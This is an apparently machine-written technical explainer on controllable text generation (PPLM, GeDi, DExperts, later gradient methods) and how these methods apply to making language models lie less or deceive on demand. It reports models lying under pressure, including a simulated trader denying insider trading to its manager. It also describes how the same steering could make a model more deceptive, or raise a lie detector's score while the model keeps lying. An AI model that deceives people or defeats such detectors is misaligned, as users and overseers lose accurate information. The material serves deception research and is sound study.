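# What controllable text generation research teaches about steering models toward or away from deception

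## Controlling generated text, and what counts as deception

Controllable text generation is the area of natural language processing that studies how to make a language model write text with a chosen property, called an attribute. In early work, the attribute was usually a topic, a positive or negative sentiment, or the absence of toxic language. Plug and Play Language Models, a method from 2019, could steer a model's writing toward such attributes without retraining the model. Researchers have since applied related tools to honesty, either to make models lie less or to make them deceive on demand so that researchers can study deception under controlled conditions.

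### How a language model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it reads the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose the text so far is "The film was" and the vocabulary holds only two tokens, "bad" with a logit of 1.39 and "good" with a logit of 0. The exponentials are 4 and 1, so "bad" has a probability of 0.8 and "good" 0.2. A sampling rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these steps:

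p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The sampling rule is separate from the model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "bad", while plain sampling takes "good" one time in five. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, that many practical rules fall between the two. One such rule divides the logits by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "good" drops to about 0.06.

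Before computing the logits, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations encode what the model has computed about the text so far, and researchers can read or overwrite them while the model generates text.

### Control as a change of distribution

The language model before any intervention is the base model, and p(x) is the probability it gives to a text. Someone who wants text with attribute a would like to sample from p(x|a) instead. Bayes' rule gives

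p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

where ∝ means "equal, once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1". The first factor keeps the text fluent. The second comes from an attribute classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text is to have the attribute, and it pulls the text toward that attribute. Both are necessary. Without p(x), the word "wonderful" forty times over might be an excellent positive review.

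In the film example, suppose the classifier puts the chance of positive sentiment at 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "bad". Multiplying these by the language model's probabilities for the two words, 0.2 and 0.8, gives 0.18 and 0.08, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. Welleck and colleagues write the formula with an exponent, p(a|x)^β, where β sets the steering strength. With β = 2, the probability of "good" rises to 0.95.

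KL divergence measures how far such a change has moved the model. For a steered distribution q and a base distribution p it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / p(x) )

in units called nats. It is 0 when nothing has changed. At β = 1 the example gives 0.69 · ln(0.69/0.2) + 0.31 · ln(0.31/0.8), or about 0.57 nats, and at β = 2 about 1.35.

Perplexity is a different quantity, though papers often report it for a similar purpose. It measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and equals *e* raised to the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, its perplexity is 1/√(0.2 · 0.8) = 2.5. If both probabilities were 0.8, it would be 1.25. Lower values usually mean more fluent text, but only roughly. Welleck and colleagues describe machine translation experiments in which an exact search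 for the most probable output often returned an empty string, and greedy decoding can get stuck repeating itself.

KL divergence can also serve as a penalty. Suppose we choose the distribution q to maximize the average of ln p(a|x), minus a penalty of λ · KL(q‖p) for straying from the base model. A result that Welleck and colleagues give for any reward implies that the best q is proportional to p(x) · p(a|x)^(1/λ). This is the earlier formula with β = 1/λ, so in the ideal case, increasing the steering strength is equivalent to reducing the KL penalty.

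The ideal case is out of reach because the classifier judges whole texts and the model commits itself one token at a time. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of only twenty tokens, and nobody can score them all. Practical methods are therefore approximations, and they differ mainly in where they intervene:

- Researchers can change the activations while the model writes.
- They can leave the activations alone and reweight the next-token probabilities just before sampling.
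- They can let the model finish several texts and keep the one that a classifier scores best, which is known as reranking or best-of-n.
- They can train the weights, so that the model itself moves toward the wanted distribution.

There is also the prompt, which costs almost nothing to change and is the natural comparison for everything else.

The simplest way to change activations is to add a steering vector, a fixed direction v, at one or more layers. The activation h becomes h + αv, where α is the steering strength. Researchers often compute v by averaging the activations on texts that have the attribute and subtracting the average on texts that lack it. In their survey *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that this method assumes the model already encodes the information needed for the desired output. The formula h + αv has no classifier and no term for p(x), so only a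 small α keeps the text close to what the base model would write.

### Truth, honesty and lies

Whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker believes as well as on the words, while whether a film review is positive depends on the words in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies when he tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, even though the comrade turns out to be there. Someone who sincerely but wrongly reports that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied.

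Applying this to a language model requires a working definition of belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. The paper's formal definition of a lie keeps the traditional condition that the speaker intends the false statement to be believed. The benchmark does not check for that intention, because intention is very hard to establish in a model. Instead, it uses prompts written so that a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, and it counts an assertion as a lie if the model believes the assertion is false. According to the article *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers have argued that the intention to be believed is not a necessary condition for lying even in humans.

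*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether a model aims to mislead. In one experiment, a simulated trader had acted on an insider tip, and Shkolnikov measured how strongly two open-weight models favoured denying it to their manager. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6 27B than when the manager did. This suggests sensitivity to whether the lie could work, but Gemma's effect was 59 points with positively framed questions and 8 with negatively framed ones, so it is hard to say how much of it reflects anything like an aim to mislead.

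Deception includes lying, but also misleading someone by omission or selective truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. A classifier that checks statements for falsehood would pass Mary's answer, and it would have nothing to check if she had left the date out of an account of her week. Evaluations of language models have the same gap. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks in *From Hallucination to Scheming* and found that all test fabrication, nine test omission, and only three touch on true but misleading statements.

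Shi and colleagues use "deception" for any output that systematically produces false beliefs, including hallucinations. That definition is reasonable for cataloguing harms but too coarse for deciding what to steer. In one of their examples, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts and be filling in something plausible, it may have learned in training that agreeing with users earns approval, or it may have a goal that the user's false belief would serve. The output is the same in each case, but steering toward honesty cannot help a model that lacks the facts, because that model already says what it believes.

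Deception can also be classified by whether the prompt instructs the model to deceive (instructed deception) or not (spontaneous deception). Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, built prompts for both kinds for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt contained a scenario and a true fact, which the user then asked about. The instructed version told the model to answer honestly or deceptively. The spontaneous version only supplied an incentive to deceive, and a second language model judged which answers were deceptive.

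Instructed deception is much easier to collect than spontaneous deception because the prompt supplies the label, and a large part of the research uses it. Deception in deployment is mostly spontaneous, and the two kinds overlap only partly. Luikham found that the directions separating honest from deceptive activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 across the two settings, where 1 would mean the same direction and chance was 0.011. A probe (a small classifier that reads activations) trained on instructed examples to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. The model's spontaneous deception was also mostly omission. Its unsteered answers averaged 50 for omission and 6 for fabrication on the judge's scale of 0 to 100. Part of that gap arose because the judge sometimes counted leaving out details the user did not need as omission.

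### Measuring belief and statement separately

MASK, a benchmark from Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is the most direct attempt so far to measure whether a model's statements meet the definition of a lie. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a proposition with a blank (the US poverty rate in 2020 "was" or "was not" above 5%), the true answer, a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, and usually some neutral questions about the same fact.

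According to the page for Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, evaluators give the model the pressure prompt once and record its statement, S. In separate conversations, they ask the plain question three times, for instance whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the three answers agree, they ask two related questions to check that the belief is consistent. If it is, they record it as B. A judge model translates S and B into values of the proposition, and a program compares them. S counts as a lie if it differs from B and as honest if it matches. If the model dodges the question or has no stable belief, the program records neither a lie nor an honest answer. Accuracy is a separate score that compares B with the truth. In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt itself supplies the facts, so the evaluators skip the belief questions.

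The pressure prompt has to change what the model says without changing what it believes. Ren and colleagues therefore threw out prompts that claim new evidence, because a model might reasonably change its beliefs in response. They also checked the automated verdicts against human labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement.

Scoring accuracy and honesty separately showed that, across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). In early 2025, Ren and colleagues reported lying rates from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Newer models do much better. By September 2025, Scale AI listed Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking, at an honesty score of about 95%. But the improvement has not been steady. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than its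 recent predecessors. When it judges the harm to be low, it more often goes along with system prompts that ask for claims it knows to be false.

MASK has weaknesses that matter for anyone who wants to use it to evaluate steering:

- The honesty score is 1 minus the lying rate, so evasions count in the model's favour. They and missing beliefs make up some 25–35% of responses, according to Scale AI. An intervention that only made a model vaguer, or muddled its beliefs, would raise its score.
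- The benchmark measures explicit falsehoods and leaves omission out.
- It mixes instructed and spontaneous lying, since Scale AI puts the share of prompts that directly ask for the false position at 15–25% in most categories and about half in the one on disinformation.
- The evaluators sample the pressured statement only once. Shkolnikov showed that sampling can select a false answer which the model itself ranked below the true one. This was possible in 123 of 480 test cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. How many of MASK's recorded lies are accidents of this kind is unclear.

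### The change of target

A classifier can learn p(a|x) for sentiment from labelled reviews because it depends only on the text. For honesty, the corresponding factor is p(a|x, b), where b is what the model believes, and b is not in the text. The same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest statement from another, so a classifier that sees only the sentence cannot always be right. A lie detector, a classifier that estimates whether a model's statement is a lie, therefore needs other evidence about b, perhaps from the activations or from follow-up questions. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four such detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute and concluded that current ones cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

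Interventions on activations or weights add a difficulty because they can change b along with x. If steering makes a model believe something false, its false statements are no longer lies, and it would look more honest on a test like MASK while misinforming its users just as much. None of this arises with topic or sentiment, where the model's beliefs do not matter as long as the text comes out right. Controllable generation methods were developed for those easier targets, and the question is which of them still work when the target is honesty.

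## Plug and Play Language Models: steering hidden states with a classifier's gradient

In 2019, getting a language model to write about a chosen topic usually required training it for that purpose. CTRL, for example, is a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was trained on text marked with about 50 control codes, and it has no setting for attributes outside that list. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto et al., 2019) showed how to steer an already trained model, the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, without changing its weights. The method, PPLM, attaches a small attribute classifier to the model and uses the classifier's gradient to change the model's activations as it writes.

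In Bayes' rule, GPT-2 supplies p(x) and the classifier supplies p(a|x). For topics, the classifier is a list of words. The list for Science includes "atom", "experiment" and "laboratory". Log p(a|x) is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token. For sentiment, the classifier is a single trained layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute. Its input is the average of GPT-2's last-layer activations over the text. This layer is a probe, so a probe for lies could replace it without any change to the algorithm.

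### One token, step by step

PPLM repeats the following procedure for every token:

1. GPT-2 reads the text so far. Each layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses later to look up information about that token. Together these vectors form the history, H.
2. The classifier computes log p(a|x). A word list needs only the next-token probabilities. The trained layer has to see the next token, which nobody has picked yet, so PPLM feeds GPT-2 a blend of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and the layer scores the result.
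3. A backward pass computes the gradient g of log p(a|x) with respect to the history. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the keys and values would raise the classifier's score fastest.
4. PPLM adds a step in that direction to a running change ΔH, which starts at zero. It repeats the scoring, the gradient and the step 3 to 10 times.
5. GPT-2 runs forward again with H + ΔH in place of H. This gives a new next-token distribution, and PPLM samples from its ten most probable tokens.

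The update in step 4 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here α is the step size, or steering strength, and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, computed separately for each layer. For sentiment, γ is 1, so each update has length α in each layer regardless of the gradient's length. For topics, the denominator uses the largest gradient so far in the passage. This makes updates smaller at steps where a listed word is unlikely anyway, since the aim is for such a word to appear somewhere in the passage, not at every step.

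GPT-2 has access to earlier tokens only through H, so changing H changes how the model represents what it has already written. In one Science sample, which begins "The issue focused", the update made the whole passage more scientific, including unlisted words such as "question" and "philosophers", which appear before the first listed word, "laws". Simply raising the probability of the listed words would not have had this effect.

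### Keeping the text readable

Following the gradient raises the classifier's score, but most activations with a high score do not correspond to sensible text. Dathathri and colleagues compare the result of unrestrained updates to adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier wrongly identifies as having a certain property. They use two safeguards to keep the output close to what the base model would produce.

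The first is a KL penalty. Before taking the gradient, PPLM reduces the classifier's score by 0.01 times the KL divergence between the steered and base next-token distributions. This penalty is weak. In the ideal case from the introduction, a coefficient of 0.01 corresponds to raising p(a|x) to the power of 100, which would make the classifier completely outweigh the language model. The penalty also has no gradient until the first update has moved the distribution, so it can influence at most two of the three updates PPLM makes per token for topics. PPLM probably stays close to GPT-2 mainly because its steps are short and few, but the ablation below keeps the penalty on throughout, so it doesn't test this.

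The second is geometric-mean fusion. PPLM samples the next token from a mixture of the steered distribution p̃ and the base distribution p:

p_final ∝ p̃^γ_gm · p^(1−γ_gm)

with γ_gm between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the steered distribution is split evenly between two tokens, and the base model gives one of them a probability of 0.5 and the other one in a million. With an exponent of 0.9, fusion cuts the second token from 0.5 to about 0.21. So fusion makes it harder for steering to promote words that the base model finds absurd, but a strong enough push still gets them through.

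The remaining safeguards deal with more specific failures:

- With large steps, the model starts repeating listed words. Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens greatly reduces this.
- Changing the keys and values of the whole passage made text from the word lists less fluent, so for topics PPLM changes only those of the last five tokens. With a trained classifier it changes the whole history.
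- Some samples miss the attribute despite the steering. PPLM therefore draws ten samples and ranks them by the classifier's score. It keeps the best three for topics and the best one for sentiment.
- A classifier may rank a repetitive passage highest. Before ranking, PPLM computes the share of distinct words, word pairs and word triples in each passage, and throws the passage out if the average falls below a threshold (0.85 for topics and 0.9 for sentiment).

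### Turning up the step size

Dathathri and colleagues showed the effect of the step size, α, by varying it alone while steering GPT-2's continuations of "The potato" toward Science.

| Step size α | Continuation |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (no steering) | Potato chips as a snack, and how to make them |
| 0.0001 and 0.001 | An encyclopedia-style entry on the potato plant and its uses |
| 0.005 | The potato's origins and its value as a food |
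| 0.01 | Researchers at Johns Hopkins University find that potatoes can be toxic |
| 0.02 | A study in *Nature Communications* on a gene behind the potato's taste |
| 0.03 | Max Planck researchers study how potatoes might change the human body |
| 0.04 | Grammatical but garbled sentences about electron spin resonance |
| 0.05 | One ordinary question, then "experiment experiment experiment" |
| 0.1 | "experiment" over and over, from the first sentence |

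When the text collapses at 0.05, the model still scores very well for Science, because it is about to repeat "experiment", which is on the word list. The attribute score therefore can't show when steering has gone too far. The usable range is also narrow, since steering has very little effect below 0.005 and destroys the text at 0.05. This range varies by task. Most topic experiments used 0.01 and the sentiment experiments used 0.03, while odd combinations such as a potato and religion needed two or three times the usual topic setting. Results vary even at a fixed setting. The sample at 0.03 in the table is readable, but two other potato samples at 0.03 ended in long runs of "experiment" or "science" until the researchers switched on early stopping.

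The sample at 0.01, the standard setting for topics, matters more for honesty than the collapse does. It contains the nonsensical claim that potatoes are more toxic when grown on genetically engineered wheat and corn, attributed to a real university. GPT-2 already made factual errors with almost no steering, such as placing the potato in the carrot family, but steering toward Science made the errors look like research findings, which makes them more likely to mislead a reader. This is probably not lying, because there is little reason to think that GPT-2 believed otherwise. Still, the text would pass every safeguard in PPLM, because they check only whether it is fluent and varied, not whether it is true.

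The sentiment samples show something similar. When steered toward negative sentiment, GPT-2 continued "The chicken" with "The chickenpox epidemic" and a warning about flu. When steered toward positive sentiment, it followed "The food is awful" with praise for a rock musical. Both samples matched the target sentiment by changing the subject. Optimizing a model for a high honesty score might also lead it to change the subject.

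### When reranking is enough

PPLM uses a classifier both to change activations and to rerank finished samples. Dathathri and colleagues separated the effects of these two uses by comparing four versions: GPT-2 sampled once, GPT-2 with reranking, steered GPT-2 sampled once, and steered GPT-2 with reranking. For topics, each version generated 420 passages from 20 openings and seven word lists. For sentiment, each generated 90 passages from 15 openings. Three annotators saw each pair of passages from two versions side by side and judged whether one, both or neither had the attribute, and the majority judgment was used. They also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

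| Version | Topic accuracy | Topic fluency | Sentiment accuracy | Sentiment fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranked | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steered and reranked | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all of the gain comes from the gradient. For sentiment, reranking alone works as well as the gradient alone without reducing fluency, and combining them works far better than either.

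Reranking can only choose among texts that the base model already writes, which is the obvious explanation for its weak result. If 11.1% of GPT-2's passages are on topic, ten samples contain about one on average, so even a perfect ranking that had to keep three of the ten would get only about 36% right. Ranking by word lists got 15.8%, so the lists also ranked the samples poorly.

In the sentiment experiments, GPT-2 wrote positive text only 3.7% of the time. If the samples were independent, ten of them would include at least one positive text about 31% of the time. Reranking produced positive text 28.1% of the time, close to that ceiling. Negative text was much more common, at 34.8%, so ten samples would almost always include some. Yet reranking reached only 54.8%, limited by the classifier's ability to pick out what the annotators considered negative. Reranking is enough when the base model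 produces the attribute reasonably often and the classifier can recognise it. How well it would work for honesty depends largely on whether a model lies every time it sees a given prompt or only sometimes. Where Shkolnikov found about one sampled answer in five to be false, ten samples would almost certainly include a true one.

The percentages are less exact than they look because they depend on which methods were compared. The full version of PPLM scored 73.7% for sentiment in the ablation, 70.0% when compared with CTRL, and 61.1% when compared with weighted decoding. CTRL scored 76.7% and weighted decoding 18.9%. Weighted decoding multiplies the probabilities of suitable next tokens. For topics, it made each listed word 11 times as likely relative to the others, and scored 35.7% against PPLM's 47.8%. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting meaning in the activations is more effective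 than reweighting the output. That goes further than the evidence, since they describe their own version of weighted decoding as a weak baseline.

Perplexity did not reflect the loss of fluency caused by steering. Steering for sentiment lowered annotators' fluency ratings from 3.54 to 2.79, but average perplexity barely changed, from 42.1 for the base model to 41.8 for the steered text.

### Clickbait

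Of the attributes that Dathathri and colleagues tested, clickbait is the closest to misleading text. A clickbait headline typically withholds the one thing the reader wants to know or promises more than the story delivers. This is similar to misleading by omission, though milder, and the headline need not contain anything false. The researchers trained a classifier on a dataset of clickbait from Twitter and used it to steer GPT-2 toward the style, with the same set-up as for sentiment.

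| Version | Clickbait accuracy | Fluency | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 36.3% | 3.46 | 38.6 |
| Reranked | 48.9% | 3.25 | 33.2 |
| Steered | 33.3% | 2.85 | 54.2 |
| Steered and reranked | 60.7% | 2.97 | 42.7 |

The gradient alone did not help. Each percentage is based on 135 comparisons, so the drop from 36.3% to 33.3% is a difference of four comparisons and could easily be chance. The loss of fluency is larger and more convincing.

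Steering's failure to increase clickbait may be due more to the high base rate than to misleadingness being too subtle for a gradient to capture. Subtlety could matter because PPLM's classifier looks only one token ahead, and withholding information is a feature of the whole text, while scientific vocabulary appears one word at a time. But negative sentiment, which is not subtle, produced almost the same figures as clickbait: 34.8% for the base model, 54.8% with reranking, 37.8% with steering and 72.6% with both. With a trained classifier, a single steered sample had the intended attribute between 33% and 42% of the time for all three attributes. That was a large improvement for positive sentiment, which rose from 3.7% to 41.5%, but no improvement for clickbait, which the base model already produced 36.3% of the time.

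The classifier is another likely cause. Annotators judged more than a third of GPT-2's unsteered passages to be clickbait, so ten samples would nearly always have included one, but reranking with the classifier picked one less than half the time. The classifier's scores evidently didn't match the annotators' judgments, and following the classifier's gradient cannot fix that.

Steering did help when combined with reranking, with 60.7% against 48.9% for reranking alone. This may be because steering makes the samples more varied, so the best of ten is more extreme even though the average is no better. If this also holds for honesty, a test that draws only one steered sample per prompt would underestimate the method's effectiveness.

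### Detoxification

PPLM can also steer away from an attribute by moving the hidden states against the classifier's gradient. Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on comments labelled for toxicity and used it on two kinds of prompt. The first were ten adversarial triggers, near-nonsense strings that an attack program had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Four volunteers labelled 50 passages per trigger with steering and 50 without. The share labelled toxic was 63.6% without steering and 4.6% with it. The experiment used no reranking or repetition filter, so the change came from steering alone.

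With ordinary prompts, the share of toxic passages fell after steering from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". None of these changes was statistically significant, and with 50 passages per condition, only a large effect could have been. Across the three prompts, 15 of 150 passages were toxic before steering and 10 of 150 after.

The contrast may be due to the triggers themselves. An attack program tunes such a string to the exact computations of the unmodified model, so a change to the keys and values in any direction might stop it from working. The experiment had only two conditions, with and without steering, so it cannot separate this explanation from a real effect of the toxicity classifier. A third condition, with random changes of the same size, would have separated them. Experiments on honesty need the same control, especially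 if the lies come from elaborate prompts that might stop working after any disturbance to the model's computations.

The researchers acknowledge that almost the same mechanism could make a model more toxic. Only the sign of the gradient differs, so a lie detector used this way could equally make a model more deceptive.

### Later methods that follow a gradient

PPLM scores a text by looking one token ahead, which is a poor fit for attributes that only become clear at the end. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, addressed this with a method called Re-Control. They trace the idea of perturbing activations back to PPLM, but replace the attribute classifier with a value function, a small network that reads the last layer's activations in the middle of a response and predicts what reward the finished response will get. To train it,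 they let the model complete many prompts, scored the completions with a reward model, and taught the network to predict the final score from each intermediate state. During generation, Re-Control climbs the gradient of the predicted reward:

u ← u + α · ∇V(h + u)

where h is the current activation, V the value function and u the change, which starts at zero for each token. There is no explicit KL penalty. Small steps and a limited number of them keep u short.

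Kong and colleagues tested Re-Control on helpfulness and harmlessness. They used GPT-4 to compare answers from Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, with reference answers. Vicuna's answers were rated better 57.6% of the time without steering and 75.6% of the time with Re-Control. A fixed steering vector reached 64.3%, so recomputing the direction at every token helped. A prompt asking for helpful and harmless answers reached 66.0%, and combining the prompt with Re-Control reached 80.3%. Generation with Re-Control took about 40% longer than with the plain model.

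Re-Control fails in the same way as PPLM when it makes too many updates. As the number of updates grew, the reward rose, fell and then rose again, while two measures of text quality, the variety of the text and the similarity between prompt and response, dropped to nearly zero. A reward model that scores whole responses was as easy to exploit as a list of science words. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps Re-Control's value function and gradient steps, and adds training terms based on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

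*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-Steering, which is closer to PPLM because it follows the gradient of an attribute classifier. The classifier is a network with two hidden layers that scores several attributes at once, and a single gradient can push toward some and away from others. The researchers tested it on conversational tones and debate styles, using three open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They chose the largest step size at which a language model still rated the text coherent. That model was instructed to ignore factual correctness, so text that is fluent but false still counts as fully coherent.

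Their results show why a lie detector that reads activations should not be the only judge of steering. They measured success with a second classifier, which had the same design as the one guiding the steering but was trained on different data. For single debate styles in Llama-3.2-3B, K-Steering raised this classifier's probability for the target style by 0.56 on average, while a fixed steering vector raised it by 0.02. A language model then scored the generated text for the case where the two methods differed most, and gave K-Steering 0.37 and the fixed vector 0.38. In 15 such comparisons across different models and numbers of attributes, the classifier favoured K-Steering in all 15 and the language model in ten. Evidently, a gradient can change activations in ways that another classifier of the same kind detects but a reader does not. If a lie detector guided the steering, its reading might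 improve while the model kept lying.

Oozeer and colleagues also tested steering away from straw man arguments, which misrepresent an opponent's view and are the most misleading of their ten debate styles. For this they used a one-step variant of K-Steering, which reverses the part of the activation that lies along the gradient:

a′ = a − 2 · (a·v / v·v) · v

where a is the activation and v the gradient of the unwanted attribute's score. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how often steering worked with how strong the effect was, the variant scored 0.10 for straw man arguments and between 0.34 and 0.70 for the other nine styles. Removing a fixed direction did somewhat better, at 0.25. These scores may be low partly because the unsteered text seldom contained a straw man, in which case there was little to remove. When the researchers steered toward another style and away from straw man arguments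 at the same time, K-Steering scored 0.72, but that score also rewards the appearance of the other style.

There has been some progress on the problem of excessive steps. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, point out that two changes of the same size can have very different effects on what a model writes. They show that for small changes to the activations just before the output layer, the KL divergence of the next-token distribution is approximately

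KL ≈ ½ · variance of the changes in the logits

where the variance weights each token by its probability under the base model. Take "The film was" again, with probabilities of 0.8 for "bad" and 0.2 for "good". Raising the logit of "good" by 1 gives a variance of 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16 and an estimated KL divergence of 0.08 nats. The exact figure is 0.11. Raising both logits by 1 is a larger change, but its variance is zero, and it has no effect because softmax depends only on differences between logits. A penalty on the size of the change would discourage the harmless move more than the consequential one.

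Entesari and colleagues used this approximation as the penalty on human preference and programming tasks. Their method got the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, with diversity and coherence similar to those of plain reranking. It does not need a differentiable classifier, because it estimates the gradient from the rewards of sampled responses. In principle, the reward could come from a lie detector that asks the model follow-up questions, which PPLM could not use. However, the approximation holds only for small changes, so it may be inaccurate under strong steering.

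Other recent methods use gradients for safety. *BarrierSteer* uses classifiers on the activations to keep a model from generating unsafe text, and *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* steers models away from both needless refusals and successful jailbreaks.

### Tests of honesty

Neither the Re-Control nor the K-Steering work measured honesty. In one example from Kong and colleagues, a user asks how to lie their way to the top of an organisation. The unsteered model suggests tactics and the steered model declines. This tests harmlessness, since a model can refuse to advise liars and still lie itself. Oozeer and colleagues used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, but only as prompts for steering toward bias, refusal, toxicity and unhelpfulness.

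*ODESteer*, a 2026 method, comes closest to a test of honesty. It moves activations in many small steps, recomputing the direction as it goes. The direction is the gradient of log(p₊(h)/p₋(h)), which compares how common an activation h is among examples with the attribute and among examples without it. With equal numbers of both, Bayes' rule makes this the log-odds of an ideal classifier, so in substance the method follows a classifier's gradient, as PPLM does. Adding an ordinary steering vector is a rough, one-step version of the same procedure.

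*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports an independent test of ODESteer on TruthfulQA. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, ODESteer raised the share of true answers from 50.6% to 66.2%. The share of informative answers barely changed (96.1% to 95.9%), as did accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (51.9% to 52.9%). A fixed steering vector raised true answers slightly more, to 67.9%, but lowered informative answers to 86.8% and MMLU accuracy to 35.3%. This suggests that small adaptive steps can improve truthfulness about as much as one large fixed step, with much less harm to informativeness and general knowledge.

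The informative share matters because TruthfulQA counts a refusal as true. As *IDEEA* (2026) points out, a model that refused every question would get a perfect score for truth. ODESteer's gains did not come from refusals. But a model that repeats a common misconception may well be mistaken rather than lying, so a higher TruthfulQA score need not mean fewer lies. There appears to be no published test of whether following a classifier's gradient makes a model lie less.

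## GeDi and DExperts: reweighting the next word with smaller models

PPLM is slow because it runs GPT-2 forward and backward several times for every token. GeDi (2020) and DExperts (2021) instead run smaller language models alongside the large one and use the small models' predictions to change the large model's next-token probabilities. Because they need only those probabilities, they can steer a model without access to its weights or activations.

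### GeDi: classifying every possible next token

To apply Bayes' rule one token at a time, we need a classifier's verdict on every token that could come next. An ordinary classifier would have to read the text once for each candidate, or about 50,000 times per step with GPT-2's vocabulary. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided this by using a language model as the classifier. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on passages that each began with a code for their class, such as "positive" or "negative". Reading the text so far once with each code gives two probabilities for every candidate token, and Bayes' rule turns them into a classification. If the two classes are equally common,

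p(a|x) = P⁺(x) / (P⁺(x) + P⁻(x))

where x is the text so far plus the candidate token, and P⁺(x) and P⁻(x) are its probabilities under the wanted and the unwanted code. GeDi then multiplies the large model's probability for that candidate by p(a|x)^ω. This is the formula from the introduction, with ω as the steering strength.

Contrasting the two classes cancels whatever they have in common. Under a model trained on film reviews, words like "cinematic" are likely in both good and bad reviews. If the model gives "cinematic" a probability of 0.02 under both codes, the word doesn't change the classification, so GeDi doesn't push the text toward film vocabulary.

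Krause and colleagues tested this by having models continue the openings of book chapters. When the film-review model wrote the continuations, using the positive code, annotators thought 61% of them resembled film reviews. When it only guided GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, they thought 2% did, about the same as for GPT-2 XL without steering (3%). The guided text also scored highest for positivity, with 3.65 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.36 for the film-review model, 3.53 for PPLM and 3.18 for GPT-2 XL alone.

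This cancellation would help with honesty only to the extent that the two sets of training texts are otherwise similar. If the lies came mostly from sales role-plays and the honest statements from encyclopedias, GeDi would steer away from sales talk.

GeDi is also much faster than PPLM. GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token by itself, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM.

### DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

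Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the classification step. They fine-tuned one small model on text with the wanted attribute (the expert) and another on text without it (the anti-expert), and added the difference between their logits to those of the base model:

p_steered = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the steering strength. Adding logits is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the method multiplies the base model's probability for each token by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescales the results to sum to 1.

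Suppose a user asks a yes-or-no question. The base model internally represents the answer as no, but something in the prompt makes it likely to output yes. The expert was trained on honest answers and the anti-expert on lies.

| Answer | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 2 |
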